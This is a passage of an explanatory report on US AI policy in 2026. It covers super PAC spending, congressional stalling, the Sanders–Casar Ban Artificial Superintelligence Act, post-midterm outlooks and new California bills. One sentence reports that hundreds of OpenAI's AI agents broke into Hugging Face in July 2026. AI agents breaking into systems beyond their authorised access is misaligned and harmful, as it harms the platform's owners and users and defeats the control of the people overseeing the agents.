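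A legislator worried about the super PACs would have reason to wait until after the election. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Michigan Public in June that members were spending "little energy" on writing federal standards before the midterms. But nearly everything else in Congress had stalled too, which makes it less likely that fear of AI money was the cause. Republican leaders also opposed new rules openly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television in September that AI companies, rather than Congress, were responsible for making their products safe, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders 2026). The companies could also make their case through lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than Leading the Future spent on federal candidates in the whole election cycle.

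### Signs after the election

In September 2026, while the networks were still spending, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most aggressive federal AI bill of the year. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people, along with systems that show certain warning signs of becoming so, and would pause advanced AI development. Neither sponsor was an easy target, because Sanders does not face voters again until 2030 and Casar had got through his primary in March. A better test of deterrence would be whether members with a hard primary ahead of them cosponsor the bill.

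In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine. In December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI and that pending bills cover subjects from copyright to kill switches. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI.

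The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. After the election, Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Hearings would be weak evidence that legislators are willing to risk opposition spending, because a committee chair can hold one without asking any colleague to vote. Democrats will run the committees from January 2027 because they won both chambers, so if they pass more AI bills, much of the change will come from the replacement of members. To find out whether legislators have become less afraid of the spending, researchers will have to look at members who served in both Congresses.

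Members will also have better reasons to act than they did in 2025. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, thinks such incidents have produced "more consensus than ever" that the most advanced AI needs limits. B in the decision rule has therefore risen, so legislators could now support AI safety laws even if they fear campaign spending as much as before.

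Without waiting for Congress, California's legislators introduced bills on the first day of their new session in December covering AI systems that improve themselves and independent oversight of the developers of the most advanced models. The bills go beyond SB 53, and the Great American AI Act could override parts of them. Some industry leaders also want legal limits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.
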